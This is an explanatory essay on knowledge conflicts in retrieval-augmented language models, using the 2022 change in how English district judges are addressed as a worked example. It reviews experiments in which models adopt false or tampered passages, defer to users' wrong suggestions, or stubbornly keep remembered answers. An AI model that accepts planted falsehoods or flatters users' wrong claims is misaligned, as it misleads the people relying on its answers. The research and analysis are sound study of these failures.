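# When retrieved text contradicts a language model's normative defaults: stubbornness and over-compliance

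## What it means for a page to contradict a model's normative default

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and people use it to answer questions. Its answers draw on parametric memory and context. Parametric memory is what the model can answer from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with no document supplied. Context is the text the model receives with the question, including any pages that a search has fetched. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents and placing them in the context before the model answers. Developers use it largely because the world keeps changing after the model's cutoff, the date its training stops.

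Retrieved text can disagree with what a model learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes updated information as a common cause. Some also use the term for contradictions among the retrieved documents and for contradictions within the model's memory, which show up when rewording a question changes the answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists all three kinds. A norm that has changed since the training cutoff produces the first kind, between the retrieved text and the model's memory.

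Norms, like facts, go out of date. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) give the example of remote work, which people once saw as unprofessional and many industries now accept. A model trained mostly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic could keep repeating the older attitude. They add that researchers have worked extensively on updating a model's facts but much less on its norms.

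A normative default is the judgment or advice a model gives on a value-laden question when nobody supplies a document. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the value-laden question of whether a country should stop immigration, which requires a normative judgment, with the question of what the current immigration rate is, which requires recall.

Forms of address are a small, well-documented example. Suppose a model's training text ends in the summer of 2022, and a user with a hearing before a district judge in England asks how to address her. The model advises "Madam", which was the usual form at the time ("Sir" for a man), though "Judge" was also accepted. In December 2022, Lord Burnett, then head of the judiciary in England and Wales, and Sir Keith Lindblom, who led the tribunals, announced in *Message from the Lord Chief Justice and Senior President of Tribunals*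 that people in court should from then on address district judges, and several other ranks, as "Judge". A retrieved page reporting this change contains a norm update, which is a statement in the context that a norm has changed since the model's training.

### Where a default comes from

During pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict words in text. The text is full of people approving and disapproving of things, so the model picks up these judgments without being explicitly taught manners or morals. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) showed this for BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT descriptions of actions and looked for the main axis along which its internal representations of them varied. The axis separated actions people recommend from actions people condemn, with "kill people" at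 the far negative end.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found a richer structure in fourteen newer models, half of them without post-training (the later stage that shapes a model's conduct and expressed values). They located directions in the models' internal activity for five kinds of moral concern, including care, loyalty and authority. Pre-training alone separated these concerns, and post-training then rearranged parts of that structure.

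Models seem to acquire political opinions in the same way. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training documents of three open model families, classified their stances on eight policy issues, and compared these with the models' own responses to 239 political statements. The average correlation was 0.88, and in the OLMo 3 family it was already above 0.9 before post-training. However, each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the researchers did not alter the documents to test whether the models' answers would change. "Madam" probably has a more mundane explanation, which is that the model learns to predict the word from decades of guides and transcripts in which people say it in court.

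Post-training shapes defaults more deliberately. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. They then use preference optimization, in which people compare two answers and training makes the preferred one more likely. The data record which answer a person preferred, but not why. One annotator might prefer "Madam" because of a settled view about the respect due to judges, and another because it was the practice in 2021. Their choices look the same in the data, although only the second annotator's preference would become outdated if the practice changed.

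Bhatia and colleagues traced how stances form by questioning models at many points during post-training. When they fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the run. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Preference optimization on standard data usually changed stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express nearly the same values.

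In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of two demographic groups' survey answers. On the questions that the training covered, the models gave the majority group's answers more often than those answers appeared in the mixture. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the effect. A default can therefore be stronger than the support for it in the training data, so its strength is a poor guide to how much evidence should be needed to change it.

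### Reports, evaluations and directives

The writer of a page can contradict a model's default of calling a district judge "Madam" in three ways. The writer can report what people now hold or do, for example that English courts have dropped "Madam" for district judges. This is a descriptive norm claim. The writer can also make an evaluation, such as "calling a judge 'Madam' is disrespectful", or give a direction, such as "call her 'Judge'". Real pages mix these. In a few lines, Burnett and Lindblom describe the existing practice, praise the new form as "modern and simple terminology", and tell people how to speak in court.

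Most experiments on knowledge conflict use factual questions. Researchers record a model's answer from memory, give it a passage with a different answer, and see which answer it then gives. Descriptive claims about norms suit this design well because they are factual too. Whether English courts have dropped "Madam", for example, can be checked, and a page is evidence about it to the extent that the writer was likely to know and had reason to be truthful. If a model tends to ignore a passage about a new office-holder, there is some reason to expect it to do the same with a passage about a new form of address.

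Even so, a change in a norm may not apply to every case. The Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors in England and Wales, and its *How to address the court* (2023) gives "Judge" for district judges but still allows "Sir or Madam" for magistrates. A model that read the December notice and stopped using "Sir" in every court would have gone beyond its evidence.

The design suits evaluative claims poorly. The answer to "Is it disrespectful?" can't be checked against a reference work, and a writer who says it is disrespectful is giving an opinion, which is mostly as strong as the reasons offered for it. A model might also accept the report that courts now want "Judge" and still hold, without contradicting itself, that "Madam" was never rude. The design doesn't work for directives, because "call her Judge" is neither true nor false. Whether to follow that directive depends on who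 may give the model instructions, and developers have written their own rules about that.

### How far one page should move the answer

Stubbornness means moving less towards the context than its evidence warrants, and over-compliance means moving further. Both definitions need a standard for how much movement is warranted. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge an update by the support available when the model answers, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true. This seems right, because the model has no way to know that a careful guide is mistaken, or that a crank happens to be correct, without information that shows it.

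Bayes' rule turns the standard into numbers. Let H be the hypothesis that the norm has changed and E the fact that the search returned this page:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = (P(E | H) / P(E | not H)) × (P(H) / P(not H))

Suppose the model gives H a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The page is an unsigned guide for people without a lawyer, and its writer claims that courts now discourage "Madam". Such a page could exist even if the norm hasn't changed, because the writer may have confused England with another country or may be campaigning. If the page is 8 times more likely to exist when the norm has changed than when it hasn't, the odds become 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. A second page, equally good and independently written, multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 9, or about 88%.

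A copy of the first page adds no evidence, because once the original exists, a copy is just as likely to turn up whether or not the norm has changed. The ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 47%. Copies are easy to mistake for independent evidence. The Law Society of Ireland's *English judges scrap use of ‘sir’ and ‘madam’* (2022) appeared four days after the real notice and drew on the Law Society Gazette of England and Wales, so a search that returned both the Gazette and the Irish item would provide roughly one piece of evidence. The SRA guidance counts for more, because a regulator revising its own list a year later had reason to check that the form was still in force. The notice itself should have a ratio far above 8, because the people who issued it had the authority to make the norm they were announcing.

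A model that moves from 10% to only 15% after reading the unsigned guide is stubborn, given the benchmark of 47%. A model that moves to 90% over-complies, as does one that reaches 88% because it treats the copy as a second independent source.

However, experiments mostly record answers, which are an imprecise measure of how much a model has updated. At a 47% probability of change, it is still slightly more likely that nothing has changed, so a model that must pick one hypothesis would keep its old answer even if it had updated by exactly the right amount. A model could also switch to "Judge" while still assigning the change a low probability, because "Judge" was acceptable even before December 2022 and is therefore the safe advice for anyone with doubts about "Madam".

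One remedy is to ask models for the probabilities. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked for a prior, the likelihood of the evidence if a claim was true and if it was false, and a final probability. It then compared the final probability with the one that Bayes' rule yields from the other three figures. A model has over-updated if its final probability is higher than the Bayesian one and under-updated if it is lower. Because this checks a model against its own probabilities, it needs no answer key, and the tasks could include moral judgments and predictions of what a culture finds acceptable. Even before the prompt included anyone's opinion, the root mean square gap between the two probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, ran from about 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, both small and by now old models.

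This measures only coherence, as Atwell and colleagues point out. A model that considered an anonymous blog post a hundred times likelier if the change were real than if it weren't, and moved from 10% to 92% accordingly, would pass.

The other remedy is to vary the evidence and check whether the answers change with it. Shapira and colleagues did this with factual multiple-choice questions, attributing a contrary answer either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and the trustworthy source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 21% and 27%. Because Opus 5 seldom adopted even the trustworthy source's answer, its 21% looks more like a general reluctance to change answers than good judgment. Half of the questions paired a wrong initial answer with a correct suggestion, so some of its refusals must have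 left a mistake uncorrected. A model can also be both stubborn and over-compliant. *MillStone* (2025) summarizes an earlier test as showing that models are highly receptive to outside evidence but still prefer evidence that agrees with them.

### When the claim is about what is right

Now take a different claim, W, that saying "Madam" to a district judge is discourteous. The unsigned guide is evidence about practice. Leaving aside any arguments in it, the guide bears on W only by way of practice:

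P(W) = P(W | H) × P(H) + P(W | not H) × P(not H)

Courtesy depends almost entirely on what people accept. For illustration, say there is a 90% chance that "Madam" is discourteous if the courts have dropped it and a 5% chance if they haven't. When the guide raises the chance of that change from 10% to 47%, the chance that "Madam" is discourteous rises from 13.5% to 45%.

Custom is much weaker evidence of whether titles that mark a person's sex are unfair. When thoughtful people change their practice, that might be some evidence of unfairness, so suppose the chance that the titles are unfair is 30% if the courts have dropped them and 20% if they haven't. Reading the same guide then raises the same model's estimate of that chance from 21% to about 25%. Prior odds also tend to be more extreme on settled moral questions. If the prior is 1 in 1,000, even direct evidence with a likelihood ratio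 of 8 raises the probability to only 0.8%.

Psychologists make a related distinction between conventional rules, which hold because a group or an authority has adopted them, and moral rules, which people take to hold regardless. Yu and colleagues used this distinction to isolate moral content inside their models, with breaches of convention as the control. A model that stops using "Madam" when the courts do, but still judges cruelty to be wrong when a page reports that some group now approves of it, may be applying the same standard in both cases. Scoring the second response as stubborn would be a mistake. A page that contains a good argument is different, because the argument can bear directly on the evaluation, and then it hardly matters who wrote it.

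One remaining question is whether models resist norm updates that they were trained against more than they resist factual updates. Liu and colleagues offer a hint. They added a statement to the prompt attributing the opposing group's answer to a source. Llama models with no clear preference after the first stage of post-training switched sides on an average of 2% to 21% of questions, depending on their later training. Those with a clear preference switched on at most 5% on average. But the comparison included no factual questions, and the low rates may be appropriate because an attributed opinion is weak evidence that anything has changed.

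The other question is whether models adopt any norm stated on a page, however poor the page. The answer to both questions could be yes, because the same model could keep a trained value despite excellent evidence against it and also follow a bad blog's advice on how to address people.

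## The 2023 experiment that found both stubbornness and deference on factual questions

Researchers have found both stubbornness and deference in the same models on factual questions. They found stubbornness first. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages containing the answer to a question and replaced every occurrence of that answer with another name. In a passage about the American declaration of war in April 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When they then asked who the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

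The model was T5, a Google language model that predates chatbots, which Longpre and colleagues had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly from the unaltered passage. They then counted how often it gave the original answer (p_o), the substitute (p_s) or something else after the change, and calculated what they called the memorization ratio:

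M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Suppose a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%. Its ratio is 20/70, or about 29%, because the formula excludes the 30% of answers that are something else.

A model trained on Natural Questions, a large set of real search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the test questions. One trained on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. The models mostly did this with answers they had seen in training. For the Natural Questions model, the rate was 29.5% on its own training questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in training.

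The 1.5% is hard to interpret, though, because Longpre and colleagues had checked that the model could find the answer in the original passage, but not that it could answer without a passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio is uninformative when a model may never have known the original answer. T5 may have followed the altered passages on new questions simply because it had never learned the original answers.

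Larger models relied more on memory. The ratio on questions with familiar answers rose from under 15% for the 60-million-parameter version of T5 to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter version. Training on less relevant passages also raised the ratio, which seems reasonable, since a model does better by relying on memory when the passages it gets are useless. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

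The researchers counted the substitute as the ideal answer because they wanted systems that keep up with a changing world. If answers are judged by the evidence, "Germany" is better, since one strange sentence is far too little to overturn it. The experiment shows models keeping remembered answers, but many of those cases aren't stubbornness.

### Writing a whole passage against the model's answer

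Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the word-swapping itself caused much of the stubbornness. In one of their examples, replacing the city's name produces a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Given this passage, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." It is reasonable for a model to ignore the swapped word, because the rest of the passage still supports the old answer.

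They therefore built passages that were coherent from start to finish. The procedure, which they ran separately for each of eight models, had four steps:

1. They asked the model a question with no document and had it add a paragraph of background. Asked for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for example, a model might answer "Demis Hassabis" and describe how he founded and led the company. They discarded replies of "unknown" but kept wrong answers, because a model's memory contains those too.
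2. They chose a rival answer, such as "Jeff Dean", and told ChatGPT to write a realistic passage supporting it, inventing details where necessary. On PopQA, the main question set, the rival was the true answer whenever the model had remembered a wrong one.
3. They used a second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, to check that each passage really supported its answer. Its judgments were 99% accurate on 200 examples that the researchers labelled by hand.
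4. They showed the original model its own background paragraph and asked the question again. If the answer changed, the memory wasn't firm and they dropped the question. This happened for 3.9% of GPT-4's answers and 16.6% of those from Vicuna-33B, an open model.

In the test itself, the model saw one or more passages and chose between the remembered answer, the rival answer and "Uncertain". Xie and colleagues used the same memorization ratio, with the rival in place of Longpre's substitute. PopQA has about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. After all the checks, 9,544 of them remained for GPT-4 and 7,947 for ChatGPT.

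This design fixes the problem with T5, because the test uses only questions that the model had answered from memory, giving the same answer twice.

The models often kept their remembered answers when given word-swapped passages, as T5 had, and the larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models did so more than the smaller ones. When the passages were coherent, the models mostly switched to the passages' answers. When two passages contradicted the remembered answer and none supported it, GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9% and ChatGPT's was 3.7%. Google's PaLM 2 had the highest ratio of the eight models, at 15.8%.

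Some of the remaining resistance was sensible. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a single coherent passage that contradicted it. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, its claim contradicted common sense, or the question revealed the answer. The passages included claims that snow is black and that EuroBasket 1953 was a cycling event.

Switching was clearly right in some cases and clearly over-compliance in others. One model initially named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Another passage falsely claimed that Néma, a town in Mauritania, was the capital of the Kingdom of France. Before the checks, GPT-4's remembered answers on PopQA were correct 50.8% of the time and wrong 48.7% of the time. If the checks left that split roughly unchanged, GPT-4 gave up more than 80% of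 its correct answers for false ones, even if every answer it kept was correct. The passages were fluent and specific, which is some evidence, but an unsigned paragraph hardly seems enough to justify giving up Paris as the answer.

However, the switching may not show what a model takes to be true. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT only one irrelevant passage, it chose "Uncertain" 72.0% of the time and its remembered answer only 9.8% of the time, although nothing contradicted that answer. ChatGPT may have treated the task as a reading exercise, in which the right answer is whatever the text supports.

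### Passages on both sides

A search usually returns more than one page, and the pages may disagree. Xie and colleagues imitated this by mixing passages for and against the remembered answer, in random order. On PopQA the memorization ratios were:

| Passages for the remembered answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
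| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Xie and colleagues concluded that the models have a strong confirmation bias. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) summarizes the term's meaning in cognitive science as systematically favouring information that supports an existing belief and giving too little weight to information that conflicts with it.

The ratio is much higher when a supporting passage is present than when the model sees only contradicting ones. The paper uses this rise as part of its case for bias, but it isn't evidence of bias. A fair reader who had seen only arguments for Jeff Dean, and then saw an equally good one for Demis Hassabis, would also become less willing to answer "Jeff Dean". The better test is whether the ratio exceeds 50% when the evidence is balanced, which would mean the model favours its own answer. With one passage on each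 side, GPT-4 exceeds 50% and ChatGPT doesn't. Five of the other six models also exceed it, three of them by more than five points.

With two passages on each side, all eight models, including ChatGPT, are above 50%. But *LLM Knowledge Conflict*, the public page for the data, describes the extra passages as a mix of generated text and text from Wikipedia or human annotators. The two sides may therefore differ in quality as well as in the answer they support, so I put more weight on the simpler comparison.

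Unpersuasive passages can explain only part of GPT-4's 65.4% ratio with balanced evidence. When two passages contradicted its answer and none supported it, GPT-4 still kept the answer 8.9% of the time. If it always kept those answers and chose at random on the rest, its ratio with balanced evidence would be about 54%.

Even so, a ratio above 50% doesn't prove bias. When equally good passages support each side, their likelihood ratios cancel, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. A model that gave its remembered answer a 60% chance beforehand should still give it 60%, and should choose it every time if it has to pick one. If GPT-4 kept the answers it had remembered correctly, it was using its memory well. If it kept wrong answers just as often, it was favouring them only because they were its own. The published ratios pool right and wrong answers, so they don't show which it did.

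GPT-4's behaviour is harder to justify when one passage supports its answer and two contradict it. If each passage has a likelihood ratio of 8, like the unsigned guide to court etiquette, the three together favour the rival answer by 8 to 1. A model would then need to start out about 89% sure of its own answer just to end up undecided. GPT-4 kept its answer half the time, though its memory was right on only about half of the original questions. Keeping it that often could still be justified if GPT-4 treated the second contradicting passage as a copy of the first.

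ChatGPT showed no overall preference for its own answers when given one passage on each side, but it treated shortened passages unequally. With full passages on both sides, it chose the rival answer 56.7% of the time. When Xie and colleagues cut the rival passage down to the bare answer, that fell to 18.8%. When they cut down the supporting passage instead, ChatGPT chose its remembered answer 43.9% of the time, about the same as with full passages. This asymmetry fits the definition of confirmation bias better than the overall ratio does, since ChatGPT seems to need more argument from text that contradicts its answer. But the asymmetry may not reflect bias, because the supporting passage came from the model's own memory, so cutting it removed little that the model didn't already have.

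### Popularity and order

Xie and colleagues also sorted the PopQA questions by monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page. When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting each answer, its ratio rose to about 80% for the most popular subjects. They suggest that models stick more firmly to what they learned about subjects that come up often in training. That could be a bias towards the familiar, but it could also be reasonable, because a model is more likely to be right about a famous film than an obscure one.

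The order of the passages hardly affected GPT-4. Its ratio was 60.9% with the supporting passage first and 62.7% with the contradicting one first. For Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, the same change raised the ratio from 33.3% to 82.8%, and for PaLM 2 from 38.6% to 72.2%. Both models tended to choose whichever answer came last. Llama 2 7B's 58.4% in random order is therefore mostly an average of two large position effects, rather than a sign that it mildly prefers its own memory. ChatGPT slightly favored the passage it read first.

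GPT-4's figure for random order was 61.9% in this comparison but 65.4% in the table above, so gaps of three or four points probably mean little.

These results come from the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and several generations of models have followed. Newer models still switch their answers to match contradicting text, at least in simple tests. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the claim in a single contradicting sentence about 98% and 99% of the time, respectively.

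### What this would predict for a page about a norm

Suppose a search about how to address a district judge returns only the unsigned guide. If models treat descriptive norm claims as they treated PopQA facts, they will nearly always switch from "Madam" to "Judge". They will switch almost as readily if the writer wrongly recommends "Your Honour", as long as the page is coherent. Switching that reliably looks like over-compliance, because the page should move the model only to 47%.

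Now suppose the search also returns two older guides that recommend "Madam". When the experiment supplied two passages supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 kept its answer 91.0% of the time and ChatGPT 86.2%. Texts stating a new norm will often be outnumbered like this, because people have had decades to write about the old norm and only months to write about its replacement. The new notice may also be short, like the few lines from Burnett and Lindblom, and ChatGPT gave little weight to short texts that contradicted its memory.

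Following the majority makes sense when the question is who directed a film, but much less when it is whether a practice has changed. A guide from 2015 would recommend "Madam" whether or not the courts changed the rule in December 2022, so its likelihood ratio for the change is 1 and it shouldn't count against the notice. A model that counted pages would be stubborn here even if it had no bias towards its own memory. The PopQA test didn't ask models to work out which passage was newer, so it doesn't show whether they would discount the old guides.

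A single page can cause a milder version of the same problem, because a writer announcing a change usually mentions what it replaces. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models real documents that corrected their wrong answers. The models rarely kept a wrong answer, but they did so more often when it also appeared in the document. In one case, the wrong answer was "Beyoncé", and the document named Coldplay as the headline act at a Super Bowl and Beyoncé as a guest. Adding the wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text", raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 12.5%. A notice to say "Judge" instead of "Madam" might therefore be slightly less effective than one that mentions only "Judge".

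## Later factual tests: confidence, plausibility and the task decide

After 2023, researchers tried to work out when a model follows a page and when it keeps its own answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured two likely influences: how confident the model was in its remembered answer and how implausible the page's answer was.

ClashEval tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, with and without an excerpt containing the answer. To alter the answers in the excerpts, the researchers multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved dates by up to a century, and changed names slightly, significantly or comically. "Bob Green", for example, could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". The models were often wrong without an excerpt, so the test includes cases where only the excerpt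 is right as well as cases where only the model's own answer is right.

| Model | Kept its own right answer against a wrong page | Adopted the wrong page's answer | Adopted a right page's answer over its own wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
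| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

Among these older models, Claude Opus resisted wrong pages far more often than GPT-4o and accepted correct ones just as often, so its resistance wasn't a general tendency to keep its answers.

Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability that a model gave to the words of its original answer. The higher the confidence, the less often the model adopted the excerpt's answer. In the steepest case, a 10-point increase in probability came with a 4.5-point drop in adoption. Adoption also fell as the alterations to the excerpt grew. For example, GPT-4o originally answered that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a House committee in 1975, though the correct year was 1976. It switched to 1965 when the excerpt gave that year, but stayed with 1975 when the excerpt gave 1899.

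Both effects follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 60% chance, and the retrieved page favours a rival answer with a likelihood ratio of 8. If the model gave the rival a 30% chance before reading the page, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the rival, and the model should switch. If it gave the rival only a 1% chance, the odds become 15 to 2 in favour of its own answer, and it should keep that answer.

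It is harder to tell whether the models moved by the right amount. The excerpts came from a clinical reference site, the Associated Press and Wikipedia, and a careful reader who didn't suspect tampering would often defer to such text. The standard prompt also included an instruction to answer using the retrieved text. So some of GPT-4o's 60.8% is probably reasonable deference.

Lai and Huang (2026) found the same effect of prior knowledge in newer models in *FutureBench*. They took 3,629 questions about dated news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each. They asked each model the question without a passage, then supplied one and told the model to give the answer it believed if the passage and its own knowledge conflicted. On events from before its cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 33.1% of the questions it had answered correctly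 from memory and 76.4% of the rest. On events after its cutoff, it adopted 92.0% of the false answers.

A norm update is a mixture of these cases. It also happens after the cutoff, so it is new to the model, but the model already has an answer and may give it with high confidence.

### An attempt to reconcile the findings

*Conflicts in Texts* describes the findings that models rely on memory and that they rely on documents as seemingly contradictory. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, argued that the experiments had put models in three different situations, or regimes, each with its own main influence on which source the model followed.

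In the first regime, the model sees one document and nothing draws attention to its own answer. The theory predicts that the document's quality determines whether the model follows it, and that the model's certainty hardly matters. To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 PopQA questions, sorted them by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and put a one-sentence false claim before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the claim for 100% of the least-viewed subjects and 98.7% of the most-viewed. Adoption rates also varied little for three of the other four models, but Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 94.7% to 72.0%.

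This test is incomplete because every document was the same kind of bare sentence, so document quality never varied. Adoption was also near 100%, which left little room to detect an effect of confidence. In ClashEval, where models also saw a single document but adopted it less readily, confidence mattered.

In the second regime, the model has its own answer in context alongside the contradicting text, and its certainty is predicted to determine which it follows. The test placed the model's earlier reply in the conversation, then supplied the false claim and repeated the question. Overall adoption of the false claim fell from 99.1% to 85.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 98.4% to 84.0% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 adopted the claim for 94.6% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.0% of the most-viewed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's adoption rate hardly changed.

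However, the message with the false claim also said that a new source disagreed, which the first test hadn't done. That warning and a tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers may each explain some of the drop. GPT-5.5 still adopted the claim 98.2% of the time when a single message simply told it what it had answered before.

That single-message version also gives evidence on whether models keep right answers more often than wrong ones, which the pooled ratios from 2023 couldn't show. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false claim for 56.6% of the questions it had got right and 83.0% of those it had got wrong. GPT-5.5 adopted it about 98% of the time in both cases.

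In the third regime, the instructions determine which source the model should use. Jeripity Venkata gave models the same false sentences on 100 questions under two instructions. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document essentially every time. When models were told to use their own knowledge and that the document might contain errors, the rate was 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. Changing the instruction had the largest effect of any change in the study.

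The evidence for the second and third influences is fairly good, but the boundaries between the regimes are less convincing. Jeripity Venkata places conflicting passages in the second regime, but moves experiments with 50 to 100 passages back into the first because memory stopped mattering in them. If an experiment can be classified only after its result is known, the theory doesn't predict much.

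Applying the theory to norms also requires caution because most of the test facts were stable, such as who directed a film. For these facts, the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry didn't predict resistance. Jeripity Venkata notes that earlier researchers, who included changing and disputed facts, found edit counts a better predictor than popularity. Norms like the one about "Madam" are more like the changing facts.

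### When the task calls for memory

GPT-5.5 followed the instruction to "use your own knowledge" almost perfectly, perhaps partly because some of the false answers were easy to reject. They were random answers of the right type, so some were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used better contradicting passages. They asked each model about a question in several wordings and kept the question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then prepared passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. If a model's answer was that debris from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradicting passage might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one might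 attribute them to a dance party.

They put the same conflict into five tasks:

- copying the relevant sentence from the passage
- answering from the passage alone
- answering from memory alone
- combining memory with the passage
- answering from two passages that disagree

For the last two, a correct response had to include both answers. Contradiction made little difference to copying but lowered scores on the tasks that needed knowledge.

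Relative to its instructions, GPT-5.2 was over-compliant when told to answer from memory alone and stubborn when told to answer from the passage alone. On the memory task, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. On the passage task, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. The effect of plausibility may be somewhat overstated, because the plausible passages came from existing datasets while GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones.

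Sun and colleagues also added explanations of why the rival answer was correct. For Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy on the passage-only task from 28.5% to 42.2% and lowered it on the memory-only task from 18.4% to 6.4%. Repeating the passage to reach the same length, without adding reasons, helped about as much or more on passage-only tasks and distracted the models less on memory-only ones.

Instructions can also change whether a model relies on the passage or its own knowledge, even when their wording doesn't make this obvious. Lai and Huang tested a prompt that asked models to check whether the passage was trustworthy but also to treat it as their main basis for answering. On events before the cutoff, this prompt raised adoption of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1. It also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%,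 mostly because the model declined to answer.

The instruction to prefer the passage seems to have caused most of the increase in false answers. On 902 later questions, o4-mini adopted 82.3% of false answers under the original prompt, 97.3% when told to prefer the passage without checking it, and 95.6% when told both to check and to prefer it. The prompts also differed in other wording, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of checking from that of priority. Another weakness is that Gemini graded answers to passages it had written itself. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of Gemini's labels in a sample of 200, but no person checked them.

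As a remedy, Lai and Huang warned the model that the passage might be misleading and gave the model's own knowledge precedence. On the earlier events, this recovered 98.9% of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost to false passages under the checking prompt, and barely changed any model's accuracy with true passages.

The instruction would be a risky remedy for norm updates. GPT-5.1 could already answer 1,422 of the 1,825 paired questions about earlier events, so most of the true passages agreed with its own answers. The December 2022 notice about district judges is also true, but it contradicts what the model learned, so a model that followed the instruction would keep using "Madam".

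### Wording, repetition and the source's label

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller) tested 31 open-weight models, mainly on false statements about capital cities. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Models also relied on memory more for often-mentioned countries, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 and absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Perhaps newer models are trained on so much text that they learn even obscure capitals well. If so, a country's popularity is becoming a poor substitute for measuring a model's confidence directly.

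The wording of the prompt made a large difference. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B preferred the remembered capital 0.0% of the time in a plain question-and-answer format. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is", it did so 95.0% of the time. One wording is therefore a poor basis for calling a model stubborn. The exact numbers may not carry over to chatbots, because the researchers gave the models raw text rather than the chat format that people normally use.

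Repetition also had a large effect. With one extra copy of the false statement, every model in the older Pythia family chose the false capital 85% to 97% of the time. A copy adds no evidence, so any shift it causes in a model's answers is over-compliance.

A claim's influence also depends on its apparent source. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions of common sense and school mathematics. They added right or wrong claims to the questions, attributing them to the user, to a document, or to both, with one claim from each in either order. For GPT-4o on common-sense questions, they estimated that a correct claim multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 11 if it came from a document and about 8 if it came from the user. Having answered the question correctly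 without any added claims multiplied the odds by about 70.

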